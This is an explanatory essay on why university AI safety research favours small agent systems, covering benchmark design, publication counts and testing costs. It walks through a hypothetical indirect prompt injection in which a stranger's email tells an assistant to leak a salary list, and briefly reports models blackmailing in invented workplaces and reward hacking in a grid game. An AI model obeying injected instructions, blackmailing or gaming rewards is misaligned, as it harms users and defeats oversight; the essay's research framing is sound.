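# Why academic AI safety research favours small agent systems, and whether it matters

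## What a small agent system is and what is being claimed about it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems come to do harm and how to prevent it. AI companies, government institutes and universities all do this research. University groups often take a language model that a company has trained, build a small agent around it, put the agent in an invented office or website, and record what it does wrong. How common these studies are, why researchers choose them and whether they leave the worst dangers unexamined are separate questions, but the answer to each depends on what "small" means.

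### From language model to agent

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer trains it on huge quantities of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so university groups mostly work with models that somebody else trained. Groups with API access pay a company for the ability to send text to its model over the internet and get text back, but they never see the weights or the training data. Groups using an open-weight model download its weights and can run and alter the model themselves. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and it usually loses that status within a year.

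An agent is a language model that not only answers but also acts in steps through tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, and sees the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new text. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. By "plan" they mean only that the model produces output we would associate with planning in a person. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called the scaffold.

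Researchers test the agent itself because the scaffold affects both what it can do and how safely it behaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test of 50 tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. Those scores are roughly one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio means little. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives one reason to expect some difference, which is that a scaffold feeds the model longer and messier input than a list of questions does.

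They usually do this in a sandbox, a closed test environment where the agent's actions have no outside effect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

### An email assistant, fifty times over

Suppose a group wants to know whether an outsider can make an email assistant act against its user. The group writes three tools that open messages, open files in the user's folder, and send an email with an attachment. The tools use a data structure instead of a real mail server. It holds twenty invented messages and a dozen invented files, including a salary list, and "sending" an email just adds an entry to an outbox. A short program sends the model the tool descriptions and the user's request through an API, runs any tool call the model writes, and adds the result to the model's input.

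A user asks an AI assistant to read this morning's mail and confirm Thursday's meeting with Dana. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the salary list to an outside address before doing anything else. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection: hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to separate instructions from data. The stranger's instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. The attack succeeds if the model then outputs calls that open the salary list and send it, and fails if the model only writes to Dana.

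For every trial, the group saves the exact model version and settings, the model's text, each tool call with its arguments, each result, and the state of the mailbox before and after. Two small functions then score the trial without relying on the assistant's own account of what it did. One searches the outbox for a message to the attacker's address with the salary list attached, and the other searches for a reply to Dana that confirms Thursday.

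The same model can respond differently to the same input, so one run settles little. The group runs 50 trials without the stranger's line and 50 with it. Say that Dana gets her confirmation in 41 of the clean trials. That is a rate of useful work (the usual term is benign utility) of 41/50, or 82%. Say that the 50 attacked trials come out like this:

| | Salary list stays private | Salary list goes out |
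|---|---|---|
| Dana gets her confirmation | 31 | 8 |
| Dana gets no confirmation | 7 | 4 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, here (8 + 4)/50, or 24%. Debenedetti and colleagues use a strict definition of utility under attack, which counts only the trials in which the agent did the user's job and did nothing for the attacker, here 31/50, or 62%. A careful study reports both measures, because an assistant that refused to open any mail would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

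Because 50 trials is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval around 12 successes is wide, from about 14% to 37%. If a second model leaked the list in nine of 50 trials, we couldn't reasonably call it safer. The trials also repeat a single message, so they measure only that message's effect.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich, is the real counterpart of this example. It has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging system, a travel agency and a bank. Within each one, every user task is paired with every attacker task. The workspace has 24 tools, 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629. In a typical pair, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. Fixed functions check the final state, as in the email example.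 If a second language model judged the transcript instead, an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

### Four senses of "small"

The email study is clearly small, but "small" could refer to several things. The model might have few parameters, belong to a cheap tier or be an old release. The agent might have few tools and permissions, such as three tools and no command line. The task might be short and unrealistic, such as a handful of steps in a mailbox of twenty invented messages. Or the study might involve few agents and low stakes, such as one assistant and a fictional salary list.

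These can vary separately, and the model is the easiest to change without changing the rest. The group with the invented mailbox can change one setting in its program and run the same 50 trials on the strongest model any company sells. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran five models in the same scaffold and varied only the API endpoint, the address to which the program sends its text. Debenedetti and colleagues ran ten models, nearly all of them through the providers' APIs. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 inside a sealed container with copied websites. The surroundings, however, stay small. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks, of which 34 use a sandbox and 26 give the agent only a fixed set of tools.

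A "small agent system" is best read as a set-up that a university group can build and run, with few tools, short tasks and a closed environment. The model inside it can be any size. A critic who misses this may dismiss a result as applying only to weak models when the model tested was among the best on sale. Researchers may also write "tested on GPT-5" as if GPT-5 could have done damage in the test environment.

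But small models appear more often than the word "frontier" in abstracts would suggest. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 academic evaluations with the best publicly available model at the time of testing. The median paper fell short by 10.45 points on a capability index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers it covers come from applied fields such as medicine, law and education, so the figure bears on safety research only by analogy, but the same pattern isn't hard to find there. *ClawSafety* describes its five models as frontier models, and they include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same months, Li and colleagues were already using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

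Through an API, researchers can study only what a company chooses to sell, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about the systems that developers use internally. The company also sets the terms of access. Debenedetti and colleagues had to leave Claude 3 Opus out of their in-depth analysis because the provider restricted how fast they could query it.

In an older sense, from before language models could use tools, a small agent is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning), usually in a toy game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of such games on small grids of squares, built around problems chosen with very powerful future systems in mind. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts language models into the same grids. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stopped going round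 the course and collected its reward by stepping on and off a single arrow.

### What would count as catastrophic

In AI safety, catastrophic risk usually means the risk of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Legislators have needed a definition that is easier to apply. California's statute, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The statute defines a frontier model by the computing power that went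 into it, more than 10^26 operations, and not by what it can do. Its threshold for harm is far lower than the harm discussed in most arguments about catastrophe, but a leaked salary list would still fall well below both.

The distance is partly in the stakes and partly in what a test measures. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, and a test of its communication skill alone would not reveal why.

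An attack success rate depends on both capability and propensity. The email assistant leaks the list only if it follows the stranger's instruction and also manages to find the file, attach it and send it. A less capable model may follow the instruction but fail at a later step, and its low score will look like caution. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that the more capable models they tested tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial remedy in AgentDojo, which is to give the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it, and see whether it can do the job.

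Even a clean measurement of this kind concerns an agent that an outsider has misled. Some catastrophic scenarios, such as a model evading its developer's control, can happen without an outsider, but they require a system with the capability to do great damage and a propensity to do it, or at least not to stop.

### Three claims

The complaint that academics study toy agents while the large danger goes unexamined runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

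The plainest claim is that academic safety research concentrates on small agent systems. Whether this is true depends on what one counts. The figure of 34 sandboxed benchmarks out of 40 covers only agent benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how much of university safety research concerns agents rather than, say, the inner workings of models or the theory of how to train them.

Another claim is that low cost, the pressure to publish and the appeal of a concrete result draw researchers to such systems. The email study, for example, needs no training run, produces a percentage and involves a harm that anyone can picture. But other kinds of safety research, especially theory, are also cheap, so low cost alone cannot explain a preference for agents. Publication records don't show researchers' motives, and Gringras and Salahshoor, whose study covers thousands of papers, say they do not know why researchers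 chose the models they tested.

The most important claim is that this concentration leaves catastrophic risk understudied. That could be false even if academics studied only email assistants, because companies and government institutes might be covering the rest, or the small studies might be informative after all. Whether they are informative depends on construct validity and transfer. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, the 24% figure might reflect the assistant's resistance to injection, or it might reflect the wording of one stranger's message. Transfer is whether a finding made on one system holds for a more capable system or a freer setting, and it can fail separately for each sense of "small". A result from a frontier model in a toy mailbox needs no extrapolation to a stronger model until the next release, but it needs a great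 deal of extrapolation to an agent with a company's real accounts and a month to work. With a small open-weight model, the main doubt is whether the result holds for a stronger model, however realistic the test setting is.

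## Publication counts: what academics and companies study

One could test whether academic safety research concentrates on small agent systems by taking a large set of safety papers and comparing the share of university papers that are about agents with the share of company papers that are. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The available substitutes suggest that agents are a fast-growing but still minority topic in academic safety research, and that companies had published little on agent safety by early 2025. Apart from one catalogue of benchmarks, these sources don't report how large or realistic the test environments were, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether the systems studied are small.

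### Six universities and five companies

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six US universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from the public research database OpenAlex. They roughly halved the set by searching for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to narrow it to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then assigned each paper to exactly one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

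One of the eight categories is multi-agent and agentic safety, which covers single agents as well as groups of them. Strauss and colleagues call this research "notably absent" from company output, despite the boom in agent products. They give no academic total for the category, so universities may have published almost as little.

The rule of one category per paper also hides agent work. "Testing and evaluation" includes benchmarks and "privacy and security" includes adversarial attacks, so a prompt injection benchmark could have gone into either. AgentDojo, the best-known example, would not be in the sample because it came from ETH Zurich. The data also stop in March 2025, early in the year when the number of agent benchmarks grew fastest.

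Strauss and colleagues count papers in two ways, which shouldn't be mixed. The raw count includes every paper in full and gives the universities 795 safety papers and the companies 383. The adjusted count credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, which lowers the totals to 438 and 255. Companies account for 33% of the safety papers by the raw count and 37% by the adjusted one. The universities wrote more safety papers mainly because they wrote more papers overall. By the adjusted count, safety made up about 12% of their generative AI research and about 16% of the companies'.

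Company papers were cited more often, however, averaging 78 citations across all generative AI research compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities did. Universities stood out on ethics and bias, a topic the companies had largely abandoned.

### What counts as a safety paper

The share of safety research that studies agents depends on how many papers count as safety research, and researchers disagree widely about that number. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) presents a separate classification and compares it with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both.

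Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of those papers as safety. *Whose Safety?* classified only 27.3% of them as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. The two classifications matched much more often on ethics, for 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had given that label. The disagreement over safety is mostly about definition, because Roytburg and Miller follow a broad tradition that includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, which *Whose Safety?* puts in a separate class.

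Neither definition is wrong, but the total can shrink by almost three-quarters depending on which is used, so it is a poor basis for a percentage. This problem especially affects studies of prompt injection, which one reader may classify as safety and another as computer security.

### Company papers up to 2024, and since

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them by hand, with a language model as a check. Of these, 31 were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. None were about multi-agent safety, meaning the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

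That zero excludes some research on agents, because Delaney and colleagues had no category for a single agent with tools. A company study of an email assistant would have been counted under robustness or safety evaluations. They also left out unpublished work and anything a company released in a form other than a paper. According to a LessWrong post about *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counting papers is a crude method because it ignores their quality.

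Delaney and colleagues also forecast companies' incentives to study each neglected topic. They asked whether research on it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They did not expect these incentives to grow much for multi-agent safety, so they thought progress might be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

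Companies have published on agents since then. In 2025 Anthropic released *Agentic Misalignment*, which put models from several developers into invented workplaces where they could blackmail someone. That year researchers at Meta also released WASP, a test of prompt injection against web agents. Anthropic has also reported on an espionage campaign that used its model. Such reports rarely enter academic counts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its search favours formal venues over company work in preprints and blog posts, and that it found the espionage report only by following citations.

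These examples are enough to show that "notably absent" is no longer accurate, but not how much companies now publish on agents or whether universities publish more.

As for the forecast, multi-agent safety has grown, though from very little. In their catalogue of 40 agent safety benchmarks, which runs to March 2026, Li and colleagues class nine as tests of danger from interaction between agents. The catalogue doesn't cover who paid for the work, so it is unknown whether outside funding caused the growth.

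### Topics at the main conferences

The largest recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, again from titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and gave each a topic. About three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly describe recent work.

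Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Together they make up 48% of the safety papers. Multi-agent safety has 45 papers. Control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to, has nine.

There is no topic for single agents, so we have to guess the number of agent papers. Most would probably fall under red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), adversarial robustness or safeguards. If we add every smaller topic where agents are likely to appear, such as monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations, we get 984 papers, or 42%. The true share is almost certainly much lower. Adversarial robustness, for example, was already the largest topic in 2020 to 2022, before tool-using language models were common.

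Most of these papers seem to come from universities, although the analysis does not sort every author by employer. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, they appear on at most about 10% of the papers whose full text was available. Other companies would add to this share, and the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations. The counts also depend heavily on how papers are assigned to companies, since Google DeepMind's total drops from 107 to 42 if only papers led by its researchers count.

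On this evidence, academic safety research concentrates on how models work internally and how to train them, if it concentrates anywhere. This counts against the simple claim that it favours small agent systems. The main reason for caution is that conference proceedings leave out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Agent studies may be more common there, because a small group can finish one quickly and post it the same week.

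### From two benchmarks to forty

Benchmarks give more support to the impression that everyone is studying agents. Li and colleagues found two agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 in total by March 2026, with the sharpest growth in 2025. They counted only benchmarks that tested a language model that could use tools, run code or act in an environment, measured safety explicitly, and came with enough material for others to repeat the test. One of the earliest, MACHIAVELLI, put models into text-based adventure games and recorded when they behaved unethically to score points.

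The growth is real, but it does not show that researchers turned to agents from other topics. The 38 benchmarks after 2023 average about 17 a year, compared with two in 2023. Safety papers at the three conferences also increased, from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025. Because the whole field grew so much and the 2023 benchmark count was so small, nobody can tell whether agents made up a growing share of safety research.

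One benchmark can also give rise to dozens of later studies, which a catalogue of benchmarks leaves out, so in that respect 40 is an underestimate of the activity. But 40 benchmarks in three years is still a small number compared with more than 2,000 conference papers on safety.

The catalogue also doesn't show who does the work, because Li and colleagues recorded each benchmark's year, venue, peer-review status and method, but not its authors' employers. Many of the benchmarks come from universities, but some, such as WASP, do not.

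### The missing comparison

A few studies compare academic and company work on agents, but none compares publication counts. The closest is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the defences in academic papers with those in 21 agent products. Most of the products rely on a person. Sixteen let someone limit what the agent can access, and 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Academic papers tend to propose automatic defences. Five recent ones propose ways to keep an agent to its user's intent without human judgement, and eight propose ways to label which inputs the agent should trust. None of the 21 products used either method.

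The paper's explanation is that companies have learned from experience to prefer human approval. That may be right, but new methods also take time to reach products, so a method's absence from products is weak evidence that it fails. This comparison of academic papers with company products also doesn't show how many papers companies write on agent safety.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) reviews 114 studies of agents that write software together and reports where the researchers worked. Universities produced 57% of the studies, companies 35% and mixed teams 8%. Commercial interest is stronger in this neighbouring field, so the proportions may not carry over to safety. Company work tends to appear outside academic databases. The review included such material, but it still warns that company studies are less likely to appear in its sources.

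Companies' own websites are another possible source. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts the posts there to estimate how much of each company's output concerns safety. It describes counting posts as a serious weakness, because a post means something different at each company, and suggests counting preprints instead.

Nobody has directly tested the idea that academics concentrate on agent systems, and do so more than companies. It is an inference from the surge in benchmarks, company publication counts that stop in 2024 and early 2025, and the low cost of agent experiments. A direct test would not be hard. It would involve taking the preprints of the past two years, labelling each as agent work or not, recording the first author's employer, and checking a few hundred labels by hand.

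### How much safety research needs a frontier model

Low-budget academic work would be at a serious disadvantage if most safety results required the most capable models inside the test environment. In a 2026 post, a LessWrong contributor tried to measure how many did, using 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The sample came from three annual overviews of technical AI safety research, so it reflects what the people who compiled them thought worth listing.

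A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each contribution from 1 to 4. It had the text, the publication date, the models that the researchers used and the strongest model of the time. The score expresses how far the central result depended on frontier capability:

- A score of 1 means that the result did not depend on experiments with AI models at all, as with a set of mathematical definitions and proofs about reward hacking.
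- A score of 2 means that non-frontier models were sufficient. The example is a training method that researchers demonstrated on Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, and two older specialised ones.
- A score of 3 means that stronger models improved the work, but that the central finding also held below the frontier. *Agentic Misalignment* belongs here. It included frontier models such as Claude Opus 4, but DeepSeek-R1, which the scoring placed below the frontier, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials in the main scenario.
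- A score of 4 means that the result required a frontier model. An example is OpenAI's work on training its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering.

Using a frontier model does not earn a 4. The question is whether the researchers could have established the same result without one.

The classifier gave scores to 477 contributions and found too little evidence for the other 44. Only 13, or 2.7%, scored 4. Another 32.9% scored 3, 52.0% scored 2 and 12.4% scored 1. The proportions differ among the most cited work, here the top quarter by citations per year, and between contributions with and without an author from a frontier company:

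| Contributions | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 with a score | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The 96 most cited | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Frontier company involved | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| No frontier company involved | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Frontier companies took part in 36.3% of the contributions with known affiliations, but in 52.0% of the most cited ones. These figures count every contribution with at least one company author, so they include work that university researchers led. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers attract more citations in general, and fame or a large audience could produce the same pattern, so the difference doesn't establish that access to strong models makes research more influential.

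The 32.9% is probably too high. The contributor checked ten papers by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. The other five scores differed by one point, and the classifier's score was the higher one in four of them. The classifier separated 2s from 3s poorly because it treated any measurable gain from a stronger model as enough for a 3.

None of those disagreements involved a score of 4, but that isn't very reassuring, because a sample of ten would usually contain no paper with that score. A better check rescored 100 papers under instructions that leaned towards finding dependence on frontier models. Even then, only 5% scored 4. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier rarely finds frontier dependence, though it could still be making the same error under every set of instructions.

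Much of this is encouraging for low-cost agent research. Most published safety results did not need the best model available, and a group that can afford only older or open-weight models can still find results that hold more widely. Of 330 contributions for which the analysis could compare model access, 64.2% used both open and closed models, which a university group can get through downloads and API access.

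However, agent tests mostly belong to evaluations and benchmarks, the subfield where capability matters most often. It was the only subfield with a median score of 3, and 62.5% of its contributions scored exactly 3. By contrast, 86.5% of interpretability work and all 43 theoretical contributions scored 1 or 2. On these numbers, a group that wants to do good research on a small budget would have more reason to choose interpretability or theory than agents.

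Control and monitoring, the part of agent research closest to the fear of losing control of AI systems, had the largest share of 4s of any subfield, at 8.9%. Its researchers design ways to supervise a model that may be working against them, and they can't test that supervision properly with a model too weak to get round it. In evaluations, researchers can often use a weaker model to show that a behaviour exists and a stronger one to find out whether it still matters, but in control research they may learn nothing useful from the weaker model.

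The 2.7% is also affected by selection, because it is a share of the research that people managed to carry out and publish. A group without access to a frontier model will not attempt a study that requires one, and a company that does such a study may not publish it. If hardly anyone outside the companies could do frontier-dependent work, it would be rare in the published record however badly it was needed. The count therefore shows that researchers have found plenty to do without the strongest models, but not whether the work they could not do was more important, which is a question about risk.

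## Surveys and costs: why university groups choose agent work

University groups can't afford to train a frontier model, but they can test one as an agent for a few hundred dollars. This is the main support for the claim that low cost draws academics to small agent systems. But other safety research can be cheap too, so cost better explains why agent studies stay small than why researchers study agents at all. The evidence about motives is also indirect, because surveys of academic computing have mostly asked researchers what hardware they have, not how they choose their topics.

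### Four GPUs for days at a time

Researchers train and run language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions how many GPUs they could use. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computing power from a cloud company, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower.

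The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people unhappy with their hardware may be over-represented. Even so, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) used both the four-GPU and 85% figures in November 2026, when the figures were two and a half years old.

A larger study supports the first number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. But only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. In 46% of the cases where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, the author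 reported more GPUs than the paper did.

Researchers have been short of computing power for years. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 language-processing researchers from universities and companies. Of those who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, and 57% of all participants had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic labs built about 65% of the most computing-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. It also describes academics moving to topics that need less computing and to models that companies had released for free.

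This history explains why universities don't train frontier models, but not why they would choose agents over the other work they can do. Most of Khandelwal's respondents used their GPUs to run models, train small ones, or fine-tune existing ones (train them a little further), and 57% used them to analyse models. A researcher can use the same four GPUs to examine the internal numbers of a small open-weight model or to test the model with an email tool. In Hao and colleagues' data, only papers that trained a model from scratch used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

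Agent research isn't always cheap. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Agent papers were among those that reported the most powerful hardware, well ahead of older topics such as syntax. But the comparison covers only papers that named their GPUs, so it may leave out groups that rent a model through an API. Some of the agent papers probably also train agents rather than only test them. Some agent research is therefore expensive, though the typical university safety test isn't.

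### What a training run and an agent test cost

Four GPUs would take roughly 2,000 years to complete a training run at the threshold above which California's statute calls a model a frontier model. That threshold is 10^26 operations. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of an H100, a data-centre chip that 10% of Khandelwal's respondents could use, the four together perform 1.6 × 10^15 per second. The run would then take 6.25 × 10^10 seconds.

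Chips twice as fast would still need 1,000 years. The assumptions are also generous, because a model of that size wouldn't fit into the memory of four GPUs, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on manufacturers' figures were about six times too optimistic for an untuned set-up. Small models need far less computing. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from timed training steps that four well-tuned GPUs could repeat the run in 18 days. A university group can therefore run controlled training experiments, but each one may take up its whole machine for most of a month.

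The agent test is one pass through the 629 attack cases in AgentDojo. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than an English word. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at every step the scaffold has to resend the tool descriptions and the record of earlier steps. Debenedetti and colleagues report up to 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions and up to 7,000 tokens of data for a task. This estimate assumes six calls to the model per case, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That makes 48,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per case, or about 30.2 million and 1.9 million for the whole pass. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, without discounts.

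| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One pass of 629 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $159 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $396 |

If each call takes ten seconds, the pass takes ten and a half hours with calls run one at a time, and far less with several cases run in parallel.

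The assumption about length matters most. Some AgentDojo tasks need 18 tool calls. If every case did, with the full 11,000 tokens of input each time and 2,000 tokens of output, the bill for Claude Fable 5.2 would be about $2,000. Discounts would lower the bill. Anthropic halves the price for work that can wait, and on Fable it charges a fortieth of the normal price for input stored from an earlier call.

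A publishable study needs more than one pass. Ten models, four attacks and three repeats make 120 passes, which would cost about $9,500 at Sonnet's price and $38,000 at Fable's. These are substantial sums for a university group, but less than the roughly $85,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues calculated for a machine with four A100 GPUs, an older data-centre chip. A group can avoid the API bill by running an open-weight model on GPUs it already has. The survey question was about renting computing power, so the 85% without a cloud budget may still have money for an API.

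Renting a model also limits what a group can study, because the company keeps the weights. Even the limited access to fine-tuning is shrinking, as OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Researchers studying the strongest closed models are therefore mostly limited to experiments on behaviour. This is a better argument than GPU counts alone for why groups would favour agent work, because agent tests, unlike interpretability research, don't require the weights. But testing a chatbot with a list of questions doesn't require them either, and it costs less.

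### Tools that only appear to work

Labour can cost more than tokens. To test an agent that handles bank transfers, a group needs a working copy of a bank, with accounts, rules, error messages and a way to reset everything after each trial. It has to do the same for every other tool the agent uses.

ToolEmu, an early benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, avoids most of this by using a language model to simulate the tools. To add a tool, the researcher writes a few paragraphs describing it, its inputs and the kind of result it returns. When the agent calls the tool, a second model receives the description, the call and the earlier steps, and writes a plausible result. If the agent asks to transfer $500, for example, the second model might reply that the transfer went through, although there is no bank and no program written to imitate one.

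According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu covers 311 tools and cut testing time from about eight hours in a real sandbox to about 15 minutes. At that speed, a student can try an idea in the morning and drop it by the afternoon.

The saving comes with less reliable results. When people checked the failures that ToolEmu had flagged, they confirmed 68.8% as real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. We should expect about 31 of every 100 flagged failures to be doubtful, but we can't tell from this how often ToolEmu flags a safe agent. In tests of prompt injection, the hidden instruction might also fool the model that simulates the tools, which is the same problem that Debenedetti and colleagues raise about model judges.

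Only one of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue uses a language model to imitate its tools. Most use ordinary code that works on invented data, like the mailbox of twenty messages. This code takes more work to write but gives the same result every time. Scoring is usually automatic too, since 28 of the 40 use fixed rules. Once the code exists, researchers can test a new model by changing the model name and paying for another run. To repeat a study with human participants, they would have to recruit and pay people again.

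### Deadlines, grants and reviewers

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines and low acceptance rates. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a workshop of AI and computing specialists for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of research. Participants described groups that ran experiments continuously to meet one deadline after another and chose research topics to suit the equipment they could reliably get. Students do much of the work, and they need well-defined projects that they can finish and publish in time to graduate.

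An agent benchmark fits this description well. It has a clear end point, it needs no scarce equipment, and even disappointing results can be reported in a table. Hao and colleagues found a median project length of 123 days among the authors they surveyed, and a student could plausibly build and run a modest agent benchmark in that time. But the workshop participants were speaking about AI research in general, and their account would apply equally to a short interpretability project on a small model.

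A new benchmark can also be enough for a paper. NeurIPS has had a datasets and benchmarks track since 2021, and AgentDojo appeared there in 2024. But benchmarks are not the usual route to publication. Hao and colleagues classed 47.4% of papers as presenting new algorithms, 31.7% as empirical studies and 1.5% as toolkits, leaving at most about 19% for datasets and benchmarks.

Using little GPU power also doesn't seem to reduce a paper's citations much. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported power in each year from 2020 to 2023, but received 27% to 32% of the citations. With other factors held constant, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations.

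Funding could also lead university groups to choose agent work. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. They argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they think most important, though they present this as a possibility that the field should investigate. Funding pressure could also reduce agent research if the money favours large projects on national priorities, or increase it if researchers fall back on projects that need no grant.

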